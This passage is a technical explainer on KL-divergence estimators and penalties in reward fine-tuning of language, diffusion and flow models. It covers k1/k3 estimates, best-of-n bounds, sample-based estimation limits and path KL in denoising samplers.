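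| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β for Qwen and most for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | That of the reversed KL, token by token | Stable |

Putting k3 in the loss is biased but still trained stably, probably because KL(q ‖ p) is also smallest when the two models agree. Its gradient therefore still pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

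The policies trained with k1 in the reward were nonetheless more accurate than those trained with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it hadn't trained on. Llama's was 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on the science questions. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient, also beat k3 in the loss alone, whether the estimate was k1 or k3.

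The reason for the gap isn't clear. Policies trained with k3 in the loss had a lower KL(q ‖ p) and more random output, but Shah and colleagues don't think these differences explain it. Part of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty, since the same β may not restrain the policy equally in the two configurations, and a smaller β generally gave higher accuracy in these experiments. On a code-reasoning task, training with no penalty did best. The study provides a lot of evidence about stability but hardly any about which estimate prevents reward hacking, because an exact check leaves the policy little to exploit.

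### Should a token pay for what comes after it?

The correct gradient for a whole text weights the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of that token's log ratio and those of all later tokens, because an early token changes the contexts in which later ones appear. A per-token estimate in the loss omits the later log ratios, and Tang and Munos call the result a partial derivative at best. With k3 in the loss, the result isn't even that, because it is the gradient of a reversed KL, averaged over contexts sampled from the policy.

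k1 in the reward includes the later tokens, but it goes wrong with GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose every answer in a group is correct. Their rewards then differ only in the KL term, and the division scales this difference up to a standard size, so β cancels out and even a tiny penalty has the force of a full reward. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using an algorithm that subtracts the average of the other answers' rewards and doesn't divide. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* keeps GRPO's division but applies it to the reward alone, then charges each token for its own and later log ratios.

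Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue the opposite. They hold that with long chains of reasoning and reliable rewards, penalising a token for the divergence of later tokens doesn't help, and that the penalty belongs in the loss even though the resulting gradient is not that of the stated objective. Their evidence comes from question-answering tasks with a search engine. WARP, an older method that penalises whole texts, averaged 10.6%, against 31.2% for ordinary GRPO and 34.8% for GRPO with a per-token penalty measured against a slowly moving reference model. WARP's reference model also moves, but WARP is a different algorithm, so the placement of the penalty may not account for the whole gap. No experiment has yet settled the disagreement with Shah and colleagues.

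### Using the whole next-token distribution

k1, k2 and k3 all use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to sample. But at every step, both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use these to calculate the exact KL for the next token at each position of a sampled text, and add the results up. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity with its exact average wherever one can compute it. For the two-output example, the method returns 0.368 every time. For longer texts some noise remains, because the contexts are still random.

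They proved that this estimate is right on average, never negative and never noisier than k1. In the film-review test it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, so it needed about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision. They also derived a gradient for this estimate, which includes the effect of each token on later ones, and trained 18 models with it and 18 with the usual k1 gradient, at various values of β. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new gradient.

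Calculating the KL exactly over the whole vocabulary adds little computing time, but storing a probability for every token at every position takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba's *top-k KL* uses less memory by computing the terms exactly only for the most likely tokens, 32 in their main runs, and estimating the rest from one extra token sampled from the remainder of the vocabulary. With a small correction, both the value and the per-token gradient are correct on average.

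In the search tasks, replacing k3 with a top-k estimate of KL(q ‖ p) raised the average from 34.8% to 42.3%. k3 also minimises KL(q ‖ p) when used as a loss, so the gain presumably comes from less noise. The usual direction, KL(p ‖ q), reached only 36.4%. Adding a term that shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the others raised this to 42.5%, which suggests that keeping the output varied also mattered. Dropping the extra sampled token made almost no difference at this setting.

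### When the samples come from an older policy

When training uses answers from a slightly older copy of the policy, the KL estimate needs the same kind of correction as the reward. This correction, called importance sampling, weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this correction for k3 in the loss, applied token by token. The correction also fixes the gradient. For a fresh sample the ratio is 1, but its gradient is ∇ln p, so differentiating the ratio times k3 gives ∇k3 + k3 · ∇ln p, the two parts of the correct gradient. In the two-output example, these are 4.44 and −2.25, which add up to the true 2.20. According to the paper, the uncorrected version is worst for tokens that are much rarer under the current policy than under the reference model, where k3's factor becomes very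 large.

The corrected gradient still ignores each token's effect on later ones. Correcting for whole texts would require multiplying the probability ratios of all their tokens, and this product is extremely unstable. If each token in a 1,000-token text is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the old policy that wrote it, the text gets a weight of about 21,000. Computing the KL exactly over all possible next tokens removes the need to weight the sampled token, but the contexts still come from the old policy.

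### The KL of best-of-n

Some policies, such as best-of-n, are sampling procedures with no network of their own. The upper bound given earlier for the KL of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can be computed without log ratios.

Assume that no output ever repeats and no two rewards are equal. Give each output a rank u, the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. Under the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n · uⁿ⁻¹, and since the reference density is 1, this is also the probability ratio. The KL is the average of its logarithm,

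ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u)

and the average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n.

The formula overestimates the KL when the same output can be sampled more than once. For example, an output with probability 0.5 covers half the range of ranks. The derivation assumes that best-of-n favours the top of that half over the bottom, but both are the same text, so the formula counts divergence that isn't there. With two equally likely outputs and n = 4, best-of-n returns the better one with probability 15/16, so the true KL is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

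Beirami and colleagues prove that the best-of-n formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in ten million, the formula is at most 0.002 nats too high at n = 100. The error can be large for short factual questions. When they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already a loose bound at n = 20. Because the formula never understates the KL, any error it introduces into published curves of reward against KL, such as those by Gao and colleagues, makes best-of-n look worse than it is.

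They also propose a better estimate, which uses the reference probability ε of the chosen output. Let s = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws include that output at all. The estimate is

s · ln(s/ε) + (1 − s) · [ln n + (n − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n]

The new estimator gives 0.50 nats in the example and never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with it.

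A related procedure keeps drawing until an output's reward reaches a threshold. If a share w of the reference model's outputs pass, the procedure multiplies the probability of each of them by 1/w, so its KL is exactly ln(1/w). Even if w is unknown, one can estimate the KL by counting draws. For example, if the first output to pass is the fourth, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83 nats. These estimates are right on average.

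### Deployment settings change the distribution

During training, developers normally measure the KL of the policy's full distribution, but users often receive text sampled from an altered one. *Top-p sampling* keeps only the most likely next tokens, adding them until their probabilities reach a set total, such as 90%, and then rescales. *Temperature* T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

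Temperature and top-p sampling can change the KL substantially. The two-output policy has a measured KL of 0.368 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, it gives A about 98.8% of the time, and its KL from the unaltered reference model rises to 0.627 nats. Top-p sampling at 90% leaves only A, which raises the KL to 0.693 nats. A temperature of 2 lowers the KL to 0.131 nats.

Top-p sampling also moves the deployed system away from the trained policy. If it keeps a share w of the probability at a given token, the KL from the full next-token distribution is ln(1/w), by the same reasoning as for the reward threshold. With p = 0.9, this is at most 0.105 nats per token, which can add up to 105 nats over 1,000 tokens. A KL limit that held during training is therefore not guaranteed to hold in deployment unless the sampling settings are the same in both.

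The estimates fail if the samples come from the altered distribution and the probabilities from the full one. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a training library, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution whose probabilities it uses. Suppose top-p sampling always returns A from the two-output policy, and the software scores it with the original probability of 0.9. k1 is then always 0.588 and k3 always 0.143. These values look precise because they never vary, but neither matches the KL of the full policy (0.368) or of the deployed one (0.693). To measure the deployed KL, a developer has to sample with the deployment settings and use the policy's rescaled probabilities. Leaving the reference model's distribution untruncated keeps the KL from becoming infinite, which would happen if truncation gave zero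 probability to a token that the policy uses.

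## Why can KL not be measured from samples alone?

The log-ratio estimates in the previous section don't work for implicit generators, such as one-step image networks. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) explain in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* that such a network defines a distribution over images, but its density is intractable. A developer can still draw samples from both models and compare them, but for images this comparison gives very little information about KL.

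### The missing density

Image models usually treat pixel values as continuous, so the KL formula uses probability densities in place of probabilities. A generator G turns a noise vector z into an image x. In the simplest case, z contains as many numbers as x and no two noise vectors give the same image. The density of the image is then given by

ln p(x) = ln(density of z) − ln |det J(z)|

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each output number with respect to each noise number. Its determinant measures how much G stretches volumes near z. If G doubles both coordinates of every point in a plane, areas grow fourfold and the density falls to a quarter.

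*Flow-Based Likelihoods for Non-Gaussian Inference* (2020) notes that the number of operations needed to compute a determinant grows as the cube of the number of dimensions. For an output of 65,536 numbers, J has 4.3 billion entries, and the determinant takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations per image. KL also requires the reference model's density at the policy's image, which means finding the noise vector that the reference model turns into exactly that image. Some flow-based models use restricted layers that make both calculations easy but the network less expressive. Ordinary image networks have no such restrictions, and if several noise vectors produce the same image, the density has to include them all.

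Multi-step flow models have a computable density, found by adding up how much the flow stretches space along the path from noise to image. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations per image and becomes vastly inaccurate with ten or fewer. Most methods that compress such a model into a few steps lose the density. Ai and colleagues train the compressed model to predict the accumulated stretching as well, and they obtained good likelihoods on two sets of small images. A predicted density may still be too rough for a KL penalty, because an error of 0.01 bits per number adds up to about 21 nats over the 3,072 numbers in an image from CIFAR-10, one of the two sets. The prediction would also have to stay accurate while reward training changes the policy.

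### Infinite KL between lookalikes

If the noise vector has fewer numbers than the image, the generator has no density in pixel space. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that the outputs of a standard network then lie on thin surfaces that take up no volume. It also shows that if two generators cover surfaces that don't coincide over some region, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, however close the surfaces are.

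For example, suppose the reference model and the policy each turn one random number into a point in a plane. The reference model's points fill a vertical line segment, and the policy's points fill an identical segment 0.01 to the right. The policy never produces a point that the reference model could produce, so the KL is infinite. If the policy's segment were tilted so that the two crossed, the KL would still be infinite, because they would share only a single point, which has probability zero.

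Reward training starts at a KL of zero, but with surfaces like these, almost any weight change that moves the surface makes the KL infinite, so the penalty gives training no useful direction.

Arjovsky and Bottou also tested how easily a classifier can exploit such gaps. They trained an image generator for up to 25 passes over the data, froze it, and trained a new classifier to tell its images from real ones. The classifier reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even when the generated images were remarkably good.

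Adding a little random noise to every output makes the KL finite, but its value then depends on how much noise is added. In the two-segment example, the KL is 0.5 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, 50 nats at 0.001, and 5,000 nats at 0.0001.

Many current generators avoid the problem of thin surfaces. From a noise vector, they produce a *latent* with as many numbers as the vector, a compressed grid that a fixed decoder turns into pixels. If the policy and the reference model share a decoder that turns different latents into different images, their images lie on the same surface. The KL between the images then equals the KL between the latents, which can be finite but still very large.

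### Nats don't track visible change

Suppose a latent has 65,536 numbers, for example 16 at each point of a 64 × 64 grid. For simplicity, assume that under the reference model these numbers are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The policy shifts each number by 0.05 standard deviations, which would be hard to see in the decoded picture. The KL for one number is 0.05²/2, or 0.00125 nats. Because the numbers are independent, their KLs add up, giving a total of about 82 nats.

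The same 82 nats could come from shifting a single coordinate by 12.8 standard deviations and leaving the others alone. A change in what the model draws can be far cheaper than either:

| Change in the policy | KL |
|---|---|
| Every latent coordinate shifts by 0.01 standard deviations | 3.3 nats |
| Every latent coordinate shifts by 0.05 standard deviations | 82 nats |
| Every latent coordinate shifts by 0.1 standard deviations | 328 nats |
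| Every picture is in a style that the reference model uses 1% of the time | 4.6 nats |
| Every picture has a defect that the reference model produces one time in a million | 13.8 nats |

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a starker example, in which a model outputs white noise 99% of the time and otherwise draws from an excellent image model. Its log-likelihood on any image is at most 4.61 nats below the excellent model's. If this mixture were the reference model, a policy could therefore go from 99% noise to only excellent images with a KL of at most 4.61 nats. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports a milder mismatch between likelihood and image quality in recent diffusion models, where those with better likelihoods often have slightly worse scores on FID, a common measure of image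 quality.

The mismatch arises because KL compares probabilities and does not measure how far apart two images are. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) note in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that KL stays the same under any invertible transformation of the data and can be large even when the samples differ very little.

A KL budget for such a generator would therefore tightly limit invisible changes while allowing some obvious ones. A budget of ten nats would allow a uniform shift of only 0.017 standard deviations per coordinate, but it would also allow every picture to show a defect that has a one-in-22,000 chance under the reference model. A budget of 82 nats would permit the invisible shift, but it would be almost worthless as a limit on rare outputs, because it would restrict only events less likely than about one in 10³⁶.

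### No more than ln N nats from N samples

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that proving from samples that the KL is at least, say, 82 nats is impractical without assumptions about the distributions. The theorem covers any procedure that takes N samples from the reference model and returns a lower bound on KL(p ‖ q) that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the two distributions are. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, this bound stays below ln N, even if the procedure is given the policy's exact distribution. Ozair and colleagues restate the result for when both distributions are known only through samples, as with two implicit generators.

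For N = 1,000, the proof constructs a decoy reference model that samples from the real reference model 999 times out of 1,000 and from the policy the remaining time. The decoy gives every output at least a thousandth of the policy's probability, so the policy's KL from it is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples from the decoy include none drawn from the policy, and in that case they are indistinguishable from samples from the real reference model. A procedure that often reported more than 6.9 nats on such samples would therefore be wrong about the decoy too often for its guarantee to hold.

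With ten thousand samples, we can therefore certify at most 9.2 nats, and with a million, at most 13.8. Certifying 82 nats would require about 4 × 10³⁵ samples, and drawing them at a billion images per second would take nearly a billion times the age of the universe.

Enforcing a KL budget requires an *upper* bound, and a similar argument shows that samples cannot provide a reliable finite one without further assumptions. Suppose that one time in N the policy produces an output the reference model never does. The KL is then infinite, but there is at least a one-in-four chance that N samples from the policy include no such output.

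These limits apply only to guarantees that must hold for every pair of distributions. If the reference model's density is known, samples from the policy go much further. McAllester and Stratos use the fact that, for any density r,

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ average of ln[r(y)/q(y)] over the policy's outputs

with equality when r is the policy's own density. In the latent example, q is a standard Gaussian and r could be a Gaussian shifted by 0.05 in every coordinate. The log ratio then averages 82 nats with a standard deviation of 12.8, so 100 samples give the KL to within about 1.3 nats. A developer who doesn't know the policy's density can fit r to one set of samples and take the average over another. A poor fit lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it, apart from sampling error.

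Modelling the densities can also help when neither is known. McAllester and Stratos tested this on *mutual information*, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if independent. Most studies of KL estimation use it because examples can be constructed with a known answer. When the true value was 106.3 nats, a method that fitted a probability model to each part gave 104.2. Estimators that didn't model the densities gave between 4.9 and 62, even though McAllester and Stratos chose the best settings for each by comparing results with the true value. However, the density-based method has no guarantee, and the data were Gaussian, which suits simple models.

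### Bounds learned by a neural network

The entropy inequality behind the earlier guarantees also gives an estimator. Rearranged, it becomes the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which holds for any function f:

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ average of f under p − ln(average of exp(f) under q)

The two sides are equal when f is the log ratio, ln(p/q). Both averages can be estimated from samples alone, so one can train a neural network to find the f that maximises the right-hand side, as a method called MINE does. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that the required number of samples grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

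The average of exp(f) causes the trouble, because extremely rare samples can contribute most of it. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this remains true even if training finds the perfect f. The quantity to average is then p/q, whose true mean under the reference model is 1, and the average over n samples has a variance of at least

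(exp(KL) − 1)/n

When the KL is 10 nats, reducing the estimate's standard deviation to 0.1 takes at least 2.2 million samples. For two Gaussians that differ only in their means, the required number of samples grows exponentially with twice the KL, so the same precision takes 49 billion.

With too few samples, the formula can give more than the true KL, so it is no longer a lower bound. In the 82-nat example with the perfect f, a million samples from each model would put the first average very close to 82. But they would almost certainly miss the rare reference samples that bring the second average up to 1. Its logarithm would typically be about −33 instead of zero, so the estimate would be about 115 nats.

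There are ways to reduce the variance, but they introduce other errors. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) picks out the true partner of an item from a batch, and its estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size. Song and Ermon's own method, SMILE, limits how large or small exp(f) can be in the second average. In some of their tests, its variance was almost a hundred times smaller than that of a related bound with similar bias. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) compared these methods on Gaussian data. The table gives the mean squared error, with SMILE's limit set at e⁵:

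| True value | Donsker-Varadhan | MINE | CPC | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits (1.4 nats) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 6 bits (4.2 nats) | 1.45 | 0.45 | 2.09 | 0.26 |
| 8 bits (5.5 nats) | 456 | 0.90 | 7.24 | 0.60 |
| 10 bits (6.9 nats) | 10,000,000 | 1.97 | 18.4 | 1.66 |

MINE and SMILE perform fairly well over this range, but the range ends at 6.9 nats. On images with large true values, SMILE did worse than MINE.

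The true mutual information is usually unknown for real images, so Song and Ermon checked whether the estimates were consistent with each other. One test estimated the information between an image and its own top rows, then did the same for two unrelated images together, which should double the estimate. When many rows were included, the estimates from MINE, CPC and SMILE barely increased. A method that modelled the densities passed this test almost perfectly but failed others, including one where the right answer was zero.

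### Classifiers that find the task too easy

A classifier trained on equal numbers of images from the policy and the reference model can estimate the log ratio directly. It outputs the probability that an image came from the policy. The ideal output is p/(p + q), where p and q are the image's probability densities under the policy and the reference model, so its log odds are log(p/q), the log ratio.

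This works while the two sets of images overlap. In the 82-nat example, each coordinate has moved by only 0.05 standard deviations, but the best possible classifier combines the evidence from all 65,536 coordinates and misclassifies only about one image in 13 billion. Many different classifiers therefore make no mistakes on a training set of any practical size, and the training loss hardly distinguishes between them. A classifier that gives odds of e²⁰ for a typical policy image already has a loss of about two billionths on that image, so raising the odds to the correct e⁸² would barely reduce the loss. The estimated KL then depends mostly on the network's design and on when training stops.

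Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this gap the density chasm and found that it typically appears when the KL is above about 20 nats. It can also appear at a lower KL, as in their example of two Gaussians with standard deviations of one millionth and 1, where the KL is only 13.3 nats. With 10,000 samples and only one parameter to learn, the estimate was still far off, and increasing the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

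Their remedy is to make the classification harder. They mix samples from the two distributions in gradually changing proportions to create a chain of intermediate datasets, then train a classifier to separate each dataset from the next. The log ratios from all the stages add up to the log ratio between the two original distributions. When two Gaussians differ only by a shift, KL grows with the square of the distance between them, so eight equal stages would turn one 82-nat problem into eight problems of 1.3 nats each.

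In the one-number example, the staged method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In another test, on Gaussian data with 320 dimensions, it was accurate for values as high as 80 nats, while a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20. This is consistent with the ln N limit because the log ratio between two Gaussians is quadratic, and Rhodes and colleagues used quadratic classifiers, which built the right structure into the method. On grids of handwritten characters, where the network had to learn more of the structure, the method was accurate up to about 35 nats.

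The stages also introduce a new source of error, because each classifier learns from its own intermediate datasets but the final sum applies every classifier to the policy's images. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem with this in their experiments, though they thought it needed further analysis.

Later work mostly makes the chain continuous and reduces the computation it needs. In *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note that earlier continuous versions often need hundreds of network evaluations per sample. They train a network to predict the total change along the path, so one evaluation can be enough. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) still describes the chasm as a basic difficulty and lists several ways to bridge it, including intermediate distributions and a shared transformation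 of the data.

### Nearest neighbours in 65,536 dimensions

Nearest-neighbour estimators need no training. For each policy sample, one measures the distance ρ to the nearest other policy sample and the distance ν to the nearest reference sample. If reference samples are scarce in that area, ν is larger than ρ. With equally many samples from both models, the formula in *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) is approximately

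KL ≈ d · (average of ln(ν/ρ))

where d is the number of dimensions. With 65,536 dimensions, an error of 0.001 in the average changes the estimate by 66 nats.

The formula also has a systematic error. In the 82-nat example, two policy samples are typically 362.0 units apart, while a policy sample and a reference sample are 362.3 apart. The nearest neighbours are only slightly closer, so the formula gives roughly 41 nats, half the true value. The error arises because the formula assumes that the density is almost constant out to the nearest neighbour, which here is nearly as far away as any other sample.

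Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, traced failures in low dimensions to the same assumption. They proved that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information when two variables are strongly related. Their correction allows the density near a point to be concentrated in a narrow tilted box, and it needed far fewer samples when the relationship was smooth.

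Assuming a smooth density ratio helps little in this many dimensions. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) proves error bounds for a KL estimator whose neighbourhoods shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(2s+d)), where n is the number of samples, s measures smoothness and d is the number of dimensions. If s = 2, a million times as many samples shrink the neighbourhoods to 37% of their former width in ten dimensions, but only to 99.98% in 65,536 dimensions.

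Distances in pixel space are also unreliable. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a small photograph by two pixels, which hardly changes its appearance, was enough to change its nearest neighbour in the training set. They also criticised estimating a model's density by placing a small Gaussian around each of its samples. On handwritten digits, this method gave a simple clustering model a higher score than samples from the true distribution.

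### When structure makes estimation possible

The number of dimensions matters less if the relevant differences involve only a few underlying features. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, obtained reliable neural estimates with as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, because ten hidden variables accounted for the dependence. They repeat the estimate on subsets of the data and check whether it drifts as the sample grows, which lets them correct the bias and flag unreliable results. They found that several other recent estimators fail or become unreliable without warning when there are no more samples than dimensions.

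Another approach is to learn a model of each distribution and calculate the KL from the models. *DIPHINE* (2026) does this with diffusion models, but its formula is accurate only if these models have learned the distributions well enough. If reward training changes only something simple, such as colour or style, either approach might give a useful estimate. Neither could rule out a rare change that doesn't appear in the samples.

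A KL estimate is harder to use as a penalty than to use for monitoring training. The policy changes at every update, so the estimator would have to keep learning. The policy would also be rewarded for images on which the estimator's output is too low, making the estimated KL a second proxy that training can exploit. Song and Ermon similarly warned that optimising estimates of mutual information may have little to do with optimising mutual information itself.

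## What replaces KL in diffusion and flow models?

A diffusion model gives no computable probability for a finished image, but it usually gives one for each denoising step. Developers can therefore calculate the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and reference models at each step, which avoids the limit of ln N nats on a KL estimated from N samples. The total is the KL divergence between the two models' denoising trajectories. It can be far larger than the KL divergence between their finished images, and it changes with the sampler's settings.

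### From single steps to whole paths

The sampler turns starting noise z into a finished image y over perhaps 50 steps. At each step, the network predicts a mean μ(x) from the current noisy image x, and the sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian with that mean and a fixed variance σ². *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) treats this as a series of decisions, where each decision is the choice of the next image and only the last one earns a reward.

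The aim is to penalise the KL between finished images, since nobody sees the intermediate steps. Because that KL is impractical to compute, the penalty uses the *path KL* instead, the KL divergence between whole sampling paths, which is provably never smaller than the KL between the images.

The proof needs only one identity. The probability of a path is the probability of its final image times the probability of the path given that image, so

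ln[p(path)/q(path)] = ln[p(y)/q(y)] + ln[p(path | y)/q(path | y)]

Averaging over the policy's paths gives

path KL = endpoint KL + average KL between the paths that lead to the same image

The endpoint KL compares the distributions of finished images, regardless of how the models reached them. The last term is a KL divergence and therefore never negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the endpoint KL.

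Path KL is also easy to compute. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the starting probabilities cancel and only the steps remain. Adding up the Gaussian formula from the first section over these steps gives

path KL = average of Σ ‖μ_p(x) − μ_q(x)‖² / (2σ²)

where the sum runs over the steps of a path sampled from the policy. Suppose the latent has 65,536 numbers, σ is 0.1 at every step, and training moves each predicted number by 0.001. Each step then adds 3.3 nats, and 50 steps add 164. The calculation takes one extra evaluation of the reference network per step.

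As with text, the gradient of this sum has two parts. One comes from the change in each step's divergence, and the other from the change in which noisy images the policy reaches. Fan and colleagues drop the second part to make training more efficient. Their update therefore ignores how an early step affects the divergence of later steps, just as a per-token estimate in the loss ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later tokens.

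### The velocity anchor

The formula becomes simpler when the steps are very short. Suppose each step lasts a time h and adds noise of variance σ²h, and the policy adds an extra drift u to the reference model's motion. The two means then differ by u · h, so the step's KL is ‖u‖² · h/(2σ²). Adding up the steps gives

path KL = ½ · average of ∫ ‖u‖²/σ² dt

Girsanov's theorem, a result about random processes, makes this limit rigorous. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) builds its penalty on this formula. *Implicit Diffusion* (Marion, Korba et al., 2024) uses the same theorem to add a KL term to the reward when it differentiates through a random sampler.

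Flow models predict a velocity instead of a mean. During pretraining, developers mix an image with noise,

x = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

and train the network to predict the velocity v, which is the average of noise minus image over all the mixtures that could have produced x. Generation runs from t = 1 back to t = 0. One can randomise it, as in Flow-GRPO, by adding noise of strength σ and correcting the drift so that the distribution at every t stays the same. The correction itself contains v, so changing the velocity by Δv changes the drift by Δv · [1 + σ²(1 − t)/(2t)]. Putting this into Girsanov's formula gives

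path KL = ∫ w(t) · (average of ‖Δv‖²) dt, where w(t) = ½ · [1/σ + σ(1 − t)/(2t)]²

In practice, most developers leave out w(t) and penalise the average of ‖Δv‖². Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this term the *velocity anchor* in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. It takes little compute and works with any sampler, including deterministic ones. But without the weights it is not a KL divergence or measured in nats, so its coefficient has no direct relation to the β used in language model training.

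### Different paths to the same images

The endpoint KL can be zero even when the path KL is positive. For example, a point might move in a plane with a drift of −x towards the centre and noise with σ² = 2. If its starting position follows a standard Gaussian, which is rotationally symmetric, so does its position at every later time.

If the policy adds a drift that rotates every point of a round Gaussian about its centre, one full turn per unit of time, the distribution of positions never changes and the endpoint KL is zero. But the paths now spiral, so the path KL grows by 2π², or 19.7 nats, per unit of time. In a latent of 65,536 numbers, paired into 32,768 planes, rotating each plane by even 6 degrees per unit of time would add about 180 nats in that time. A penalty on path KL would discourage this rotation as strongly as a change of the same size that did alter the distribution.

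Passaro and colleagues also object, in general terms, that the velocity anchor penalises changes in the sampling process even when the distribution of images is unchanged. *Score as Action* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem in which the weighted squared difference equals the endpoint KL. The rotating drift is a counterexample, and for an arbitrary policy the weighted squared difference is only an upper bound on the endpoint KL.

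The two are equal if the policy and the reference exactly reverse the same noising process. This process gradually turns images into noise, and a diffusion model learns to reverse it. When both reversals are exact, the paths that lead to a given image are the same for both models, so the last term of the decomposition is zero. An exact reversal can't contain a rotation like the one above, but a neural network can produce one. Pretraining pushes the reference towards an exact reversal. Reward training under a path penalty pushes the policy towards one only indirectly, by penalising needless changes to the path.

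### The amount of noise in the sampler

The weight w(t) is the path KL per unit of time from a velocity change whose squared length is 1. It depends on σ, which the developer chooses when running the sampler. The table shows w(t) at t = ½, halfway through generation.

| Noise σ | Path KL |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 nats |
| 1.41 | 1.0 nat |
| 0.7 | 1.6 nats |
| 0.1 | 50.5 nats |
| 0.01 | 5,000 nats |
| 0 | infinite |

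With very little noise, the reference model's next position is almost certain, so even a small deviation from it is very improbable. With no noise, any deviation has probability zero, which is why Uehara and colleagues note that their method isn't suitable for purely deterministic models. When the velocities are exact, a model's distribution of images is the same at every σ, so lowering σ changes the penalty without making the two models' images any more different. A developer who lowered σ from 1.41 to 0.1 would need a β about 50 times smaller to restrain the same change in velocity equally at this point in generation.

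The weight w(t) is smallest at σ² = 2t/(1 − t), where it equals (1 − t)/t. This is the minimum because, at that noise level, the sampler exactly reverses the noising process and path KL equals endpoint KL. At every other level, part of the path KL comes from differences in how samples reach the endpoint.

The number of denoising steps also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a single prompt with DDPO, another method that treats each step as a decision, using 50 steps per image. The average reward rose by 0.046 when they generated images in 50 steps, but by less than 0.016 in 100. Their own method, derived in continuous time, gave almost the same reward at 25, 50 and 100 steps. Much of DDPO's improvement therefore depended on a sampler setting that a user might change.

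### A bias from the starting noise

Penalising path KL can also lead to the wrong optimum. With the endpoint KL, the best policy is the exponential tilt of the reference model's images. With path KL and a fixed distribution of starting noise, the policy has to solve a separate problem for each z. Its optimum for that z is

q(y | z) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(z), where Z(z) = average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's images from z

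Each starting noise z has its own normalising constant, so the policy can improve the images it makes from an unpromising z but can't start from that z less often. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) calls this the initial value function bias and suggests that it explains why KL regularisation had seen little use in diffusion models. Language models don't have this problem, because they start from the prompt rather than from random noise.

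Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, A and B. A good image earns a reward of 1, a bad one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The reference model produces a good image 10% of the time from A and 90% of the time from B.

| Model | Starts from B | Good images from A | Good images from B | Good images overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Path KL penalty, fixed starting noise | 50% | 45% | 99% | 72% |
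| Path KL penalty, learned starting noise | 80% | 45% | 99% | 88% |
| Path KL penalty, memoryless sampler | 50% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

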